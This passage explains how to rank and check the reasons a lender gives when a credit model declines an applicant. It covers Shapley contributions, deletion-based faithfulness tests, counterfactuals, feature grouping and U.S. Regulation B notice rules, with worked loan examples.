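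Averaging across models suits a developer who wants to know which features matter for a kind of model. It is harder to justify for a declined applicant, because the lender used one model to decline her and the average includes models it never used. An adverse action notice can cite only factors that the lender scored. Averaging can also hide the main reason. Late payments were the top reason in both version A and version B, but if a lender averages the two, past delinquency and the late-payment flag get 0.6 each and fall to the bottom of the list, behind inquiries at 1.0.

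Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting a total for each group of correlated features, which would prevent this. A lender can group the features without training extra models. In all three versions, the two late-payment fields together contribute 1.2 and rank first. Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation also suggests that grouping helps, since models from different software libraries nearly always had the same leading block of features.

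The evidence that averaging produces stable rankings is weaker than it looks. In the lending simulation, DASH gave every applicant a stable top reason, but this result came from a single average of 25 models. A proper test would train a second set of 25 and compare the results. On the tumor data, the most unstable pair of features changed places in 45 percent of comparisons between single models, 30 percent between averages of 25 and none between averages of 50. But the researchers had only 50 models to draw from, so any two averages of 50 different models would have been identical.

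Caraker and colleagues also provide a test for unstable pairs. The analyst trains several models and divides the average difference between two features by its standard error. They treat the order as reliable if the result is at least 1.96. But this standard error shrinks as the number of models grows. With 25 models, a pair can just pass the test while about 35 percent of the individual models put the features in the opposite order, according to the paper's formula. The test shows whether the average order is settled, so a reviewer who wants to know whether an applicant's reasons would change after retraining should count how often they change.

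### Deletion tests of faithfulness

A ranking can pass all of these repetition tests without describing the model accurately. A program that always listed the features in alphabetical order would pass them all. To test faithfulness, the reviewer has to compare the ranking with the model's behavior, usually by deleting features and seeing how the score changes. Deleting a feature of a loan application means giving it the reference's value, as with LIME's switches.

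Two such tests apply to a list of reasons. Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when the listed features are deleted. A large fall is good because it means the score depended on those features. Sufficiency is the gap between the full score and the score when only the listed features stay, and it should be small, since the listed features are then enough to produce nearly the same score.

The declined applicant has a score of −0.2, and the reference is again the applicant with none of the four problems. Suppose one list names history and delinquency. Removing those two problems lowers her score by 2.8, to −3.0. Keeping only those two gives a score of −2.8, a gap of 2.6 from her original score. Another list names delinquency and inquiries, which have the two largest Shapley values. Removing them lowers the score by 2.2, and keeping only them leaves a gap of 1.6. The first list does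 better on comprehensiveness, with the larger fall, and the second does better on sufficiency, with the smaller gap. History and utilization have the same effects in this model, so the six possible two-reason lists produce four different results.

| Two-reason list | Score without the two | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with only the two | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
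| delinquency, and history or utilization | −3.0 | 2.8 | −2.8 | 2.6 |
| inquiries, and history or utilization | −2.8 | 2.6 | −3.0 | 2.8 |
| delinquency and inquiries | −2.4 | 2.2 | −1.8 | 1.6 |
| history and utilization | −1.8 | 1.6 | −2.4 | 2.2 |

The two tests conflict because history and utilization interact. Deleting either one removes the whole 1.6, so listing one of them raises the comprehensiveness score and listing both raises it no further. Keeping only one preserves none of the 1.6, so listing just one takes up a place without raising the sufficiency score. In a model without interactions, the same list of a given length would always score best on both tests.

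A different interaction has the opposite effect. Suppose the 1.6 penalty applied to anyone with either a short history or high utilization, and having both added nothing. For an applicant with both, deleting one feature would leave the penalty in place. A list would therefore have to include both features to get credit for the penalty on comprehensiveness, but only one to get credit on sufficiency.

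A third test, called infidelity, uses the contributions themselves instead of a list. The analyst changes some features, adds up their contributions to predict how far the score will move, and squares the error. Infidelity is the average squared error over many changes, and lower is better. If each change deletes a single feature, the narrow LIME surrogate has an infidelity of zero, because its contributions are exactly the single-feature effects. The Shapley values are off by 0.8 each for history and utilization, so their infidelity is 0.32. But if the change deletes all four features, the Shapley values are exactly right and the surrogate's prediction is too large by 1.6, so its infidelity is 2.56. Which method looks more faithful therefore depends on the changes the analyst chooses.

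### Why the criteria conflict

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses one invented model with four features, one case and three explanations. The first explanation scores best on infidelity, the second on sufficiency and the third on comprehensiveness. The model is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its score.

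Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible causes of such conflicts and argue for the third. Researchers might disagree about what faithfulness is, as people do about fairness. They might be measuring the same quantity with different errors. Or they might share a general idea of faithfulness but fill in important details differently. Everyone agrees that a faithful explanation makes a true claim about the model, but with a list of features it is unclear what the claim is. "Delinquency and inquiries" could mean that the score depends on those two features, or that they are enough to produce it.

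To make the missing details visible, they describe each test by three choices: which altered records to compare with the case, what change in the score counts in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results into one number. They rewrite eight published tests in this form. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both use a single altered record, but a fall in the score counts in the list's favor under comprehensiveness and against it under sufficiency. Under infidelity, either a rise or a fall counts in the explanation's favor if the contributions predicted it.

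The loan example supports their account. The numbers in the table are all correct, so better measurement can't remove the conflict. A reviewer who knows which claim she wants to test faces no conflict. Comprehensiveness is the relevant test if a bank's validator suspects that a notice leaves out something the score depends on, and sufficiency is the relevant test if an applicant asks whether the stated problems alone account for her high risk.

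For adverse action notices, however, Shanklin and colleagues find that the law and its purposes support a reference near the approval standard, as the previous section described, but don't settle how to treat interactions. Dividing a joint effect between two features avoids counting it twice, but it can also push both down the list, so that an applicant whose utilization was recorded wrongly gets no hint to check it. They don't propose a replacement rule. Ranking features by their individual effects would fail when an applicant has two problems and either one is enough to trigger a penalty, because fixing one alone changes nothing and neither would appear on the list.

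In an earlier project, Blattner and Spiess (2023) worked with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organization, to test whether and when the output of tools for explaining credit models helps lenders manage machine learning models as the law requires. According to FinRegLab, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* updates results first published in April 2022 and covers products from seven companies (Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI) and several open-source tools. FinRegLab distinguishes three things a lender has to identify: what drives the prediction for one applicant, what drives predictions for groups such as minorities, and what drives the model as a whole.

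In a shorter paper from the project, Blattner, Stark and colleagues focus on fairness and judge the tools by their "usability", meaning whether they help a lender look for a less discriminatory model. Usability differs from faithfulness, because an accurate list of 40 small contributions might not help a lender choose between two models. The project tested products as they were in 2022 and 2023, so its results are a poor guide to the versions lenders use in 2026, but a bank can still organize its own tests around the same three tasks.

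### Checking a lender's list

A deletion score means little on its own, but a reviewer who can submit records to the model can compare the score for the lender's list with the scores for other lists. A model with 21 features has 5,985 possible four-reason lists. Computing both comprehensiveness and sufficiency for all of them takes about 12,000 scores per applicant and reference, which is easy for boosted trees but slow for a language model. For a slow model, she can compare the lender's list with a few hundred random ones. She should fix the reference and the list length before she starts, since either can change the result.

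In the loan example, the list with the top two Shapley values has the best sufficiency of the six two-reason lists but only the fifth-best comprehensiveness. A lender could truthfully report either result, so a reviewer should ask for both. She can then rule out any list that another list beats on both tests. The list of delinquency and inquiries beats the list of history and utilization on both. Pairing either history or utilization with delinquency also scores better on both tests than pairing it with inquiries. With this reference, the three remaining lists all include delinquency, but the best second reason depends on the test.

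## What the ranking says about the decision

The declined applicant's score would have to fall by at least 1.5, from −0.2 to −1.7, for her to get the loan. Either a longer history or lower utilization would be enough on its own, bringing her score to −1.8. Removing only the delinquency would bring it to −1.4, and removing only the inquiries to −1.2, so the lender would still decline her in either case. Yet delinquency and inquiries rank above history and utilization in the comparison with an applicant who has none of the four problems. Someone reading this ranking might wrongly expect that clearing the delinquency would help her most.

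They rank low because the Shapley value splits their joint effect of 1.6 between them. The threshold also affects which corrections would win approval, but it doesn't change her features' contributions.

| Threshold | Smallest sets of corrections that would win approval |
|---|---|
| −1.3 | history; utilization; delinquency |
| −1.7 | history; utilization; delinquency with inquiries |
| −1.9 | any two of the four, except history with utilization |

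Shanklin and colleagues give a similar example. A short history and high utilization together raise the log-odds by 4, a delinquency raises them by 3 and inquiries by 2.5. The ranking splits the 4 equally between the two interacting features, so a notice with two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. Correcting utilization alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed problem. The notice would still help the applicant, since correcting both listed problems would lower the log-odds by 5.5, but correcting utilization alone might have been enough.

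Ranking features by what correcting each one alone would achieve works in this case but, as Shanklin and colleagues note, fails when either of two faults is enough to trigger the penalty. The version of the loan model with such a penalty adds 1.6 for a short history, high utilization or both. The applicant's score and contributions are the same as before, because whichever feature the analyst switches first now adds the full 1.6.

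| Feature | Contribution in both models | Score after correction, if the penalty needs both faults | Score after correction, if either fault triggers the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 1.2 | −1.4, decline | −1.4, decline |
| Inquiries | 1.0 | −1.2, decline | −1.2, decline |
| History | 0.8 | −1.8, approve | −0.2, decline |
| Utilization | 0.8 | −1.8, approve | −0.2, decline |

In the either-fault model, the applicant wins approval only if she corrects both her history and her utilization. Nobody can tell from the contributions which of the two models the lender uses, but a reviewer who can run the model can find out by scoring the same file once more with lower utilization.

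### Explaining the decision instead of the score

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue that contributions, which they call importance weights, are poorly suited to explaining decisions. In one of their examples, a system acts whenever its score is at least 1. The score is A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3, and all three features equal 1, so the case scores 22. Compared with a reference of zeros, A3 has the largest Shapley value, 10, and the other two features have 6 each. Yet A3 can't affect the decision, because it adds to the score only when A1 or A2 is present, and either of those is already enough to make the system act.

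An analyst could instead compute Shapley values for the decision itself, counting a decline as 1 and an approval as 0. In the loan example this reverses the ranking. The lender declines only people who have a short history, high utilization and at least one of the other problems. History and utilization therefore get 5/12 each, and delinquency and inquiries get 1/12 each.

These values don't show how the features combine, as Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out. If a system acts only when two features are both present, each gets 0.5, and removing either one reverses the decision. Each also gets 0.5 if the system acts when at least one is present, but then reversing the decision requires removing both. A feature can even get zero when removing it would reverse the decision. This happens to A3 in their third example, because its effect is positive or negative depending on the order in which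 features are added, and these effects average out to zero.

They propose explaining a decision with counterfactuals instead. They define a counterfactual explanation as a set of features that reverses the decision when the analyst replaces their values, and that contains no smaller set that does the same. The loan applicant has three such explanations: history alone, utilization alone, and delinquency with inquiries. A reviewer can check each one by running the model.

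She can also ask which problems are enough to cause a decline. An applicant with only a delinquency and recent inquiries passes at −1.8, so the two top-ranked features are not enough. An applicant with a short history, high utilization and either of the other problems is declined. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) calls part of a record sufficient if it guarantees the model's output whatever the rest contains. The paper shows that a sufficient explanation always exists when every record has the same fields, though it may have to be the entire record.

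Fernández-Loría and colleagues tested their argument on 71,938 three-year LendingClub loans with an interest rate of 13 percent. They trained a logistic regression on 70 percent of the loans and simulated a lender that declines anyone with a default risk above 23 percent. For four declined loans, they computed Shapley values for the decision, and the loan amount ranked first each time. They then listed every counterfactual for two of these loans, replacing feature values with averages. One loan had six and the other had 15, and the only one they shared was that the loan was too large.

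Another test of the loan with 15 counterfactuals allowed only the amount and the applicant's income to change. Correcting either would have won approval. Lowering the lender's threshold by 2.5 percentage points made both corrections necessary, but each feature's Shapley value stayed at 0.5.

### Choosing among counterfactuals

An applicant with 15 counterfactuals has to decide which one to act on, and the lender has to decide how many to show her. Some models produce far more than 15. No counterfactual of this kind can contain another, so by a standard result in combinatorics, a model with 12 features, like the LendingClub one, can produce at most 924. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) defines the ideal counterfactual as the one that changes the values as little as possible, but adds that a varied set will often be more informative.

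Fernández-Loría and colleagues let the user assign a cost to changing each feature. Their program looks first for the sets of features that lower the score most per unit of cost. A feature that nobody can change gets an infinite cost. The user has to choose the other costs, and a different choice can put a different explanation first.

The explanation also depends on the replacement values. One declined applicant wanted to borrow $28,000, which was $16,122 above the average, and replacing that amount with the average would have got her approved. A second method replaced each feature with a value predicted from her other features, using a regression fitted to approved applicants. Her loan amount was only $123 higher than predicted, and the only remaining explanation was that her income was $32,568 too low.

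They take the $123 gap to mean that similar applicants commonly ask for such amounts. A more likely reason is that all the loans had the same interest rate and term, so the monthly installment, which the regression could use, nearly determines the amount. The original counterfactual has a related flaw, because it describes a loan of average size with the installments of a $28,000 loan, which no lender could offer. Counterfactuals, like contributions, can therefore depend on impossible records.

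### How often the top features offer a way to approval

Recourse is a change the applicant can make that would reverse the decision. For the loan applicant, that means paying down her credit cards, which wouldn't appear in a list of her top two features.

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) measures how often such lists leave out the useful features. It defines a feature's responsiveness score as the share of possible changes to that feature alone that would win approval. In its example, a declined applicant has three loans and no guarantor. Reducing the loans to two or none would win approval, but reducing them to one would not, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Whether she has a guarantor scores 1, because adding one would win approval, and age, which she can't change, scores 0.

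They trained models on three public lending datasets: German Credit, Give Me Some Credit (120,268 borrowers), and a set of 5,842 home equity credit lines. For every declined applicant, they listed the four features with the highest SHAP or LIME values and checked whether changing any one of them could get the applicant approved. All figures in the table are shares of declined applicants.

| Data and model | A change to one feature could win approval | SHAP list names such a feature | LIME list names such a feature | SHAP list limited to changeable features names one |
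|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity, logistic regression | 41.0% | 22.7% | 7.3% | 29.7% |
| Home equity, boosted trees | 25.3% | 17.7% | 6.8% | 20.4% |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 74.2% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 34.9% |
| German Credit, boosted trees | 68.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 32.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 72.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% | 66.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit, boosted trees | 76.0% | 56.7% | 58.2% | 69.4% |

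Cheon and colleagues emphasize how often a list contains no useful feature. For logistic regression on the home equity data, this was true of 77.3 percent of the SHAP lists. That figure makes SHAP look worse than it is, because 59 percent of all the applicants had no single-feature change that would work, so no method could have found one. Among the other 41 percent, SHAP missed such a change about 45 percent of the time.

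On German Credit, SHAP's top four features rarely included one that was useful to the applicant. Applicants could change only nine of the 36 features in that version of the data, so the top four were mostly features they could not change, such as age. When the unchangeable features were left out, the SHAP lists included a useful feature for almost half of the German Credit applicants who had one, and for more than 90 percent of those in Give Me Some Credit.

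Some declined home equity applicants could not have gained approval even by changing several features together. They made up 22 percent of those declined under logistic regression and 53 percent under boosted trees. The true shares are probably higher, because the researchers ruled out only changes that are impossible for everybody. They suggest listing only features with a responsiveness score above zero, and giving no list to people whom no single change could help. That works for advice on how to gain approval, but a lender still has to tell those people why it declined them.

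A list can also mislead by leaving out how far a feature has to change, or in which direction. Cheon and colleagues tested this using boosted trees and a version of Give Me Some Credit that kept the exact values of continuous features. One declined applicant was using 99 percent of her available credit. She would have been approved at 66 percent or at anything below about 50 percent, but not at 55 percent. Another declined applicant had a monthly income of 4,100, and a change in income alone would have led to approval only if it was a drop of at least 581. Fewer than 7 percent of the lists included any feature that met three conditions: changing it alone could lead to approval, every value beyond some point would also lead to approval, and the change was in the direction people would expect.

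These oddities are faults in the model as much as in the lists. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* says it is unrealistic that a real credit model would be allowed to reward a lower income. A lender can prevent such patterns by requiring the score to move in only one direction as each feature rises.

### Assumptions about the applicant's life

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan) points out that both kinds of explanation treat a change in a feature as an action a person can take. Suppose a lender tells an applicant to raise her income. If she moves to a better-paid job, her length of employment drops to zero, and she may be rejected again. If she waits for a raise in her current job, both features improve, and a smaller raise than the lender named may be enough. She might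 not know that length of employment counts, because the lender disclosed only income.

To compare features with different units, a lender usually relies on the spread of values in its data. One lender might treat a year of employment as equal to $5,000 of income and another as equal to $10,000, so they could give the same applicant different advice. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for her. For example, she might need a new job for its health insurance, even if staying in her old one would improve her credit.

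The advice may also stop working if the lender retrains its model. According to Barocas and colleagues, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* argues that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must honor. The change that qualifies her for a loan at a high interest rate may also not qualify her for one at a lower rate. A lender that chooses which counterfactual to disclose could choose the one that earns it the most money.

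Because counterfactuals favor features that are easy to change, they may also lead an applicant to believe that the outcome was under her control when it depended mostly on a characteristic such as race. Contributions can reveal that dependence, so an auditor needs to see both kinds of explanation.

### Small changes and the impossibility theorem

An applicant who can't pay off her cards might ask whether paying off a little would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that contributions can't reliably answer such questions for flexible models. Suppose a model uses only utilization, and the applicant, at 90 percent, scores 0.8 higher than the reference, at 20 percent. Utilization then contributes 0.8. If the score rises in a straight line between those points, paying her cards down to 80 percent lowers it by about 0.11. But if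 the score climbs to 1.0 above the reference at 80 percent and then falls back to 0.8 at 90, the contribution is still 0.8, and paying down to 80 percent raises her score by 0.2.

The theorem covers methods whose contributions add up to the difference from the reference and, in a model without interactions, each depend only on the feature's own term. SHAP and integrated gradients are two such methods. Suppose a reviewer uses a rule to judge from a feature's contribution whether raising that feature raises the score. The rule has one worst-case success rate across models where it does and another across models where it doesn't. The theorem shows that these two rates can't add up to more than 1, the total she would get by tossing a coin.

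The proof assumes that the feature can take a range of values around the applicant's, that the reference has values outside that range, and that the model is flexible enough that its behavior near the applicant doesn't limit its behavior farther away. Bending the distant part of the curve can then give the contribution any value. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough for this, but linear models are not, and most methods correctly describe the effect of a change in a linear model. A lender that requires the score to rise with utilization everywhere also avoids the problem of direction, because the curve can't fall back.

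Since the theorem is about the worst case, contributions might be more reliable for ordinary models. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit approvals. They used contributions to judge whether raising or lowering a feature by up to 10 percent of its range would increase the output. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and the plain slope of the output did much better on some of the tabular datasets.

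Correlated features can cause similar problems in much simpler models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result for models with a single group of correlated features, and a positive result for contributions assigned to whole groups.

The surest remedy is to change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs this takes. Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether changing a feature by 5 percent can move the output by 1 percent, in a model whose output never changes faster than its inputs. For one feature, she would have a 92 percent chance of detecting such an effect by trying five random values. For ten features that may change together, she would need roughly 20,000 runs.

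### Features unrelated to default

A feature can make a large contribution even if it has no relation to default on its own. Suppose a card balance combines debt that a borrower carries from month to month, which predicts default, with purchases that she will soon pay off, which don't. Another field records the purchases, and subtracting it from the balance leaves the carried debt. A good model might therefore add 0.5 to the score for every $1,000 of balance and subtract 0.5 for every $1,000 of purchases. Statisticians call a feature like the purchases field a suppressor variable.

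Suppose an applicant has a $6,000 balance, including $4,000 of purchases, and the average borrower has a $2,000 balance, including $1,000 of purchases. Her balance contributes 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 2.0 and her purchases contribute −0.5 × (4 − 1) = −1.5. The −1.5 makes it look as if heavy spenders are safer borrowers, but they default exactly as often as light spenders. A developer who deleted the purchases field as irrelevant would nevertheless make the predictions worse.

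Conditional replacement reduces the misleading contribution without removing it. If purchases and carried debt are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the contribution of purchases shrinks from −1.5 to −0.25. If the analyst groups the two fields, their joint contribution is 0.5, which correctly reflects the applicant's extra $1,000 of carried debt. To recognize a suppressor, a reviewer can check whether default rates are unrelated to the feature and whether a model trained without it predicts less well.

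### Changing the score without changing the risk

Even if a feature predicts default, changing it may not make default less likely. Fernández-Loría and colleagues distinguish the causes of a system's decision from the causes of events in the world. Anyone who can run the system can test what causes its decisions, but those tests don't necessarily show anything about what causes events such as default.

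Suppose 100 applicants with all four problems borrow from relatives to pay down their cards. Their utilization falls, each scores −1.8, and the model predicts about 14 defaults. But they owe as much as before. If the debt itself put them at risk, about 45 will default, as the model predicted at their original score. To find out whether utilization matters apart from debt, a lender could raise the credit limits of randomly chosen borrowers, which lowers their utilization unless they borrow more. It could then compare their defaults with those of borrowers whose limits stayed the same.

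A reviewer can answer some questions about a decision from the ranking alone. Others also require running the model, and still others require evidence from outside the model.

| Question | Answerable from the ranking? | What else the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the score difference from the reference does the method assign to each feature? | yes | only the names of the method and reference |
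| Does the model use this feature? | with an added test | if the contribution is zero, new scores for several records with the feature changed |
| Would correcting this feature alone win approval? | with an added test | one new score and the threshold |
| Which combinations of corrections would win approval? | with an added test | scores for the combinations |
| Which problems are enough to cause a decline? | with an added test | scores with the other features varied |
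| Would a small change raise or lower the score? | with an added test | scores at nearby values |
| Can the applicant make a change that would win approval? | with an added test | responsiveness scores and facts about her circumstances |
| Is the feature related to default? | no | repayment records |
| Would changing the feature make default less likely? | no | an experiment or other evidence about causes |
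| Did the score determine the lender's decision? | no | the lender's policy rules and records of overrides |

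## Turning the ranking into reasons for the applicant

A declined applicant normally gets a letter with a few short reasons instead of a table of contributions. To write the letter, the lender leaves out the features that helped her, combines related features, decides how many reasons to give and puts each one into words. Any of these steps can change the reasons she reads, even if every contribution is exact.

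### Contributions that count against the applicant

The score is the log-odds of default, so only a feature with a positive contribution, which raises the score, can be a reason for declining the applicant. All four contributions in the loan example are positive, but real files also contain negative ones. In the earlier example of a card balance that includes purchases, the balance contributed 2.0 and the purchases −1.5. A program that ranked features by the absolute size of their contributions could easily put the purchases second, and the letter would then list them as a reason for the denial even though they lowered the applicant's predicted risk of default.

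A lender can also get the direction of the scale wrong. A high total on a points card is good, and an analyst can set a program to explain the probability of repayment instead of the probability of default. A lender that confuses the two will list an applicant's strengths as her faults. The lender can catch this mistake by checking the sum of the contributions. In the setup that Sudjianto and Burakov use, a declined applicant always has a higher default score than an approved reference, so her contributions must add up to a positive number, and a negative total means the signs are reversed.

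The sign of a contribution can change with the reference, as it did for revolving credit in the simulated case described earlier. A lender using randomly chosen references would leave revolving credit out of that applicant's letter, while a lender using similar references would list it first.

### Grouping related features

A model may contain a dozen fields about overdue accounts, and an applicant learns little from four versions of the same reason. Shanklin and colleagues describe a procedure, proposed by Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo, in which the bank first combines related features into factors that it can explain to an applicant. Several measures of credit history might form one factor. The program then switches all the features in a factor together, so each factor gets a single contribution.

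How a lender groups features can decide their ranking. In the loan example, history and utilization tie for last place at 0.8 each, but if the lender treats them as one factor, their combined contribution of 1.6 ranks first.

| Features treated as one factor | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| none | delinquency 1.2; inquiries 1.0; history and utilization 0.8 each |
| history and utilization | history with utilization 1.6; delinquency 1.2; inquiries 1.0 |
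| history and inquiries | history with inquiries 1.8; delinquency 1.2; utilization 0.8 |
| utilization and delinquency | utilization with delinquency 2.0; inquiries 1.0; history 0.8 |

A lender could defend any of these groupings. History and utilization belong together because they affect the score only in combination. A short history and recent inquiries both suggest someone new to borrowing, while utilization and delinquency both describe how the applicant handles her existing accounts. The group ranks first in each case, partly because it combines the contributions of all its members. A lender that puts fifteen account fields in one group and leaves inquiries on their own will probably name the accounts first in most of its letters.

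Broad groups can also conceal the features inside them. Shanklin and colleagues recount that Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders are less likely to discriminate if they must explain their decisions. But if a lender filed postcode under a group called "stability", the applicant could read the letter and never recognize that "stability" included postcode.

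Some groups have a firmer basis. Sudjianto and Burakov keep balance, limit and utilization together because utilization is the ratio of balance to limit. Their measure, conditional weight of evidence, is the change in the log-odds of default from learning one feature when the rest of the file is already known. In one of their examples, a file records the same delinquency twice. Each entry scores zero because it adds nothing once the other is known, although the delinquency itself is informative. If the lender groups the two entries, the group's score reflects that information. They warn that even then the measure is not a reason for a decline, because it describes what a feature reveals about default and doesn't compare the applicant with those who passed.

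A lender should choose its feature groups before it looks at individual declines and use the same groups for every applicant. It can test whether a group is too broad by trying to describe it in one specific sentence. For example, "high use of available credit with a short credit history" is specific enough, while "credit profile" is too broad.

#### Why single contributions don't add up to a group's contribution

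A lender can save work by adding up the single contributions of a group's members if no interaction involves more than two features, as in the loan example. Otherwise, the sum may be wrong.

Suppose a different model adds 3 to the score only when an applicant has all three of a short history, high utilization and recent inquiries. The program credits the whole 3 to whichever feature it switches last. Each feature comes last in a third of the orders, so its average contribution is 1. If the lender groups history and utilization, the program switches them together. The group and the inquiries then each come last in half of the orders, so each contributes 1.5. The group gets less than the 2 found by adding the separate contributions of history and utilization, and the contribution of inquiries rises from 1 to 1.5 even though they aren't in the group.

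Adding up the values of a group's features can put a different reason first in the letter than recomputing one value for the whole group. If a delinquency adds 1.8 on its own, addition puts the group first at 2.0, but recomputing puts the delinquency first. Recomputing suits a letter better because the letter treats the group as one reason. It also takes fewer model runs, since an exact calculation needs 1,024 scores for ten features and 64 for six groups.

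Similarly, in Nair and colleagues' second case, the age of the oldest account contributed more once they had grouped the three measures of overdue debt.

The lender also has to group features before it discards the negative contributions. In the card-balance example, the balance contributes 2.0 and the purchases −1.5, for a total of 0.5. If the lender discarded the −1.5 first, it would report 2.0 for card debt and wrongly rank it above inquiries, which contribute 1.0.

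### Cutting the list

The simplest rule is to name the k factors with the largest contributions. Shanklin and colleagues point out that this is the same as choosing the k reasons with the highest average contribution. The rule takes k as given, and a fixed k can make a letter too long for one applicant and too short for another.

For Nair and colleagues' first applicant, the age of her oldest account and her two inquiry counts accounted for 3.13 of the 3.24 difference from the reference, and the other seven features together contributed 0.11. A letter that gave four single-feature reasons would have to include one of those seven, and she might spend months working on something that hardly affected her score.

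For the loan applicant, by contrast, a letter with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries but leaves out 1.6 of the 3.8. If the letter gives three reasons, the lender has to choose the third from history and utilization, which tie, and the order of the columns in its database may decide which one is listed.

A lender could instead add reasons until they cover a set share of the positive contributions, such as 80 percent. The first three features in the ungrouped list account for only 79 percent, so the lender would list all four in the letter. With history and utilization grouped, the first two factors account for 74 percent, so the lender would list all three. The number of reasons varies with the applicant under this rule, but someone still has to choose the threshold, and a small change in it can add or remove a reason.

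### What American lenders must tell the applicant

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, issues Regulation B and its official interpretation. Under the regulation's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender declines the application, the notice must either give specific reasons or state that the applicant has a right to them. In the second case, she has 60 days to ask for the reasons and the lender has 30 days to answer. Some applicants therefore never see a reason because they don't ask for one.

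A lender must give the applicant the specific, principal reasons for its decision. The official interpretation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no number, though it states that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. It also forbids a lender that uses a scoring system to leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The limit of four is therefore advice, and a lender would have trouble using it to justify leaving out a fifth factor as influential as the fourth.

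The reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may select them using either of the comparisons with other applicants described earlier, or any other method with "substantially similar" results. Both comparisons start from the applicant's score on each factor, which a points card provides directly. A model with interactions has no such scores until someone decides how to divide the joint effects between factors, and the interpretation does not specify how to do this.

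The rules on wording are more concrete.

| Proposed reason | Acceptable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Length of residence" | yes, if it was a principal reason | The lender need not explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant. |
| "Age of automobile" | yes, if it was a principal reason | The lender must name the actual factor even if its link to credit risk is unclear to her. |
| "You did not reach our qualifying score" | no | It names no factor. |
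| "You did not meet our internal standards" | no | It names no factor. |
| "We used your credit report" | no | The lender must name what it found there, such as delinquent debts. |
| "Incomplete application" | no, if the lender had enough data to decide | The lender must give the reasons for its actual decision. |

Lenders may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", which protects them from misstating the direction of a feature's effect. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, an older credit file could count for or against an applicant depending on her utilization, so "credit history too short" would sometimes be wrong. In Cheon and colleagues' tests, if only income had changed, one declined applicant would have been approved only by earning less, so a letter blaming "insufficient income" would have misinformed her. But neutral wording helps an applicant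 less when the direction is clear. For the loan applicant, "high use of available credit" is as accurate as "use of available credit" and more useful.

The CFPB also publishes sample forms with checklists of reasons, including "Insufficient number of credit references provided". A checklist suits single factors better than combinations. If the lender ticks only a short history for the loan applicant, it leaves out the factor she could have changed.

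Missing data create a conflict between the ranking and the rules. A model can treat a blank field as a sign of risk, and the blank might then have the largest contribution. But the interpretation bars lenders from giving "missing information" as a reason when they had enough data to decide. A lender with such a model can ask the applicant for the missing item before scoring her, or change how the model handles blanks.

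#### Decisions that involve more than the score

The reasons must come from the part of the process that led to the decline, so a lender that automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy has to give the bankruptcy as a reason, whatever the ranking contains.

Some lenders send applications with middling scores to a loan officer. Suppose the lender in the loan example did this for scores between −1.7 and −1.0. An officer would therefore review the applicant at −1.4, who has a short history, high utilization and recent inquiries, and might decline her because her job is unstable. The letter would then need to give reasons from both the score and the officer's review, still preferably no more than four in total.

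Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score in its decision to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. These factors explain only the score, which may be one of several things the lender considered, so they don't replace the reasons required by Regulation B. A lender that just copies the four codes that came with a purchased score has not met its duty to explain its own decision.

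A ranking doesn't satisfy Regulation B by itself, but it can supply the reasons when the score alone decided the case. The lender still has to choose a defensible reference, remove favorable factors, and describe the rest specifically and accurately. The letter doesn't have to include the contributions.

### What remains of the federal guidance

The CFPB issued one circular about notices in 2022 and another in 2023. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the first made clear that lenders using complex algorithms owe applicants accurate reasons, just like other lenders. The second covered the proper use of the sample forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on May 12, 2025.

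The duty to send notices didn't depend on the circulars. For example, the CFPB's 2023 circular quoted the comment that key factors behind a credit score are no substitute for the reasons Regulation B requires. The circular is gone, but the comment is still part of the official interpretation. The CFPB's 2026 changes to the discrimination rules also left the notice requirements in place, as Shanklin and colleagues note.

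Four months before the withdrawal, CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) described what examiners had found at auto lenders. Some of the lenders' scoring models used more than a thousand variables. The lenders had not done enough to ensure that their notices complied with the law, including in how they selected reasons for declines based on a model's score. They also had not validated the accuracy of their selection process. The examiners directed them to test and validate their methods, and the lenders responded with new policies and validation reports, which the examiners were still reviewing.

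These findings don't show that any applicant received a wrong reason. They also don't show how common the problem is, because the CFPB writes "institutions" even when a finding may concern only one. The agency didn't describe a test that a method would have to pass.

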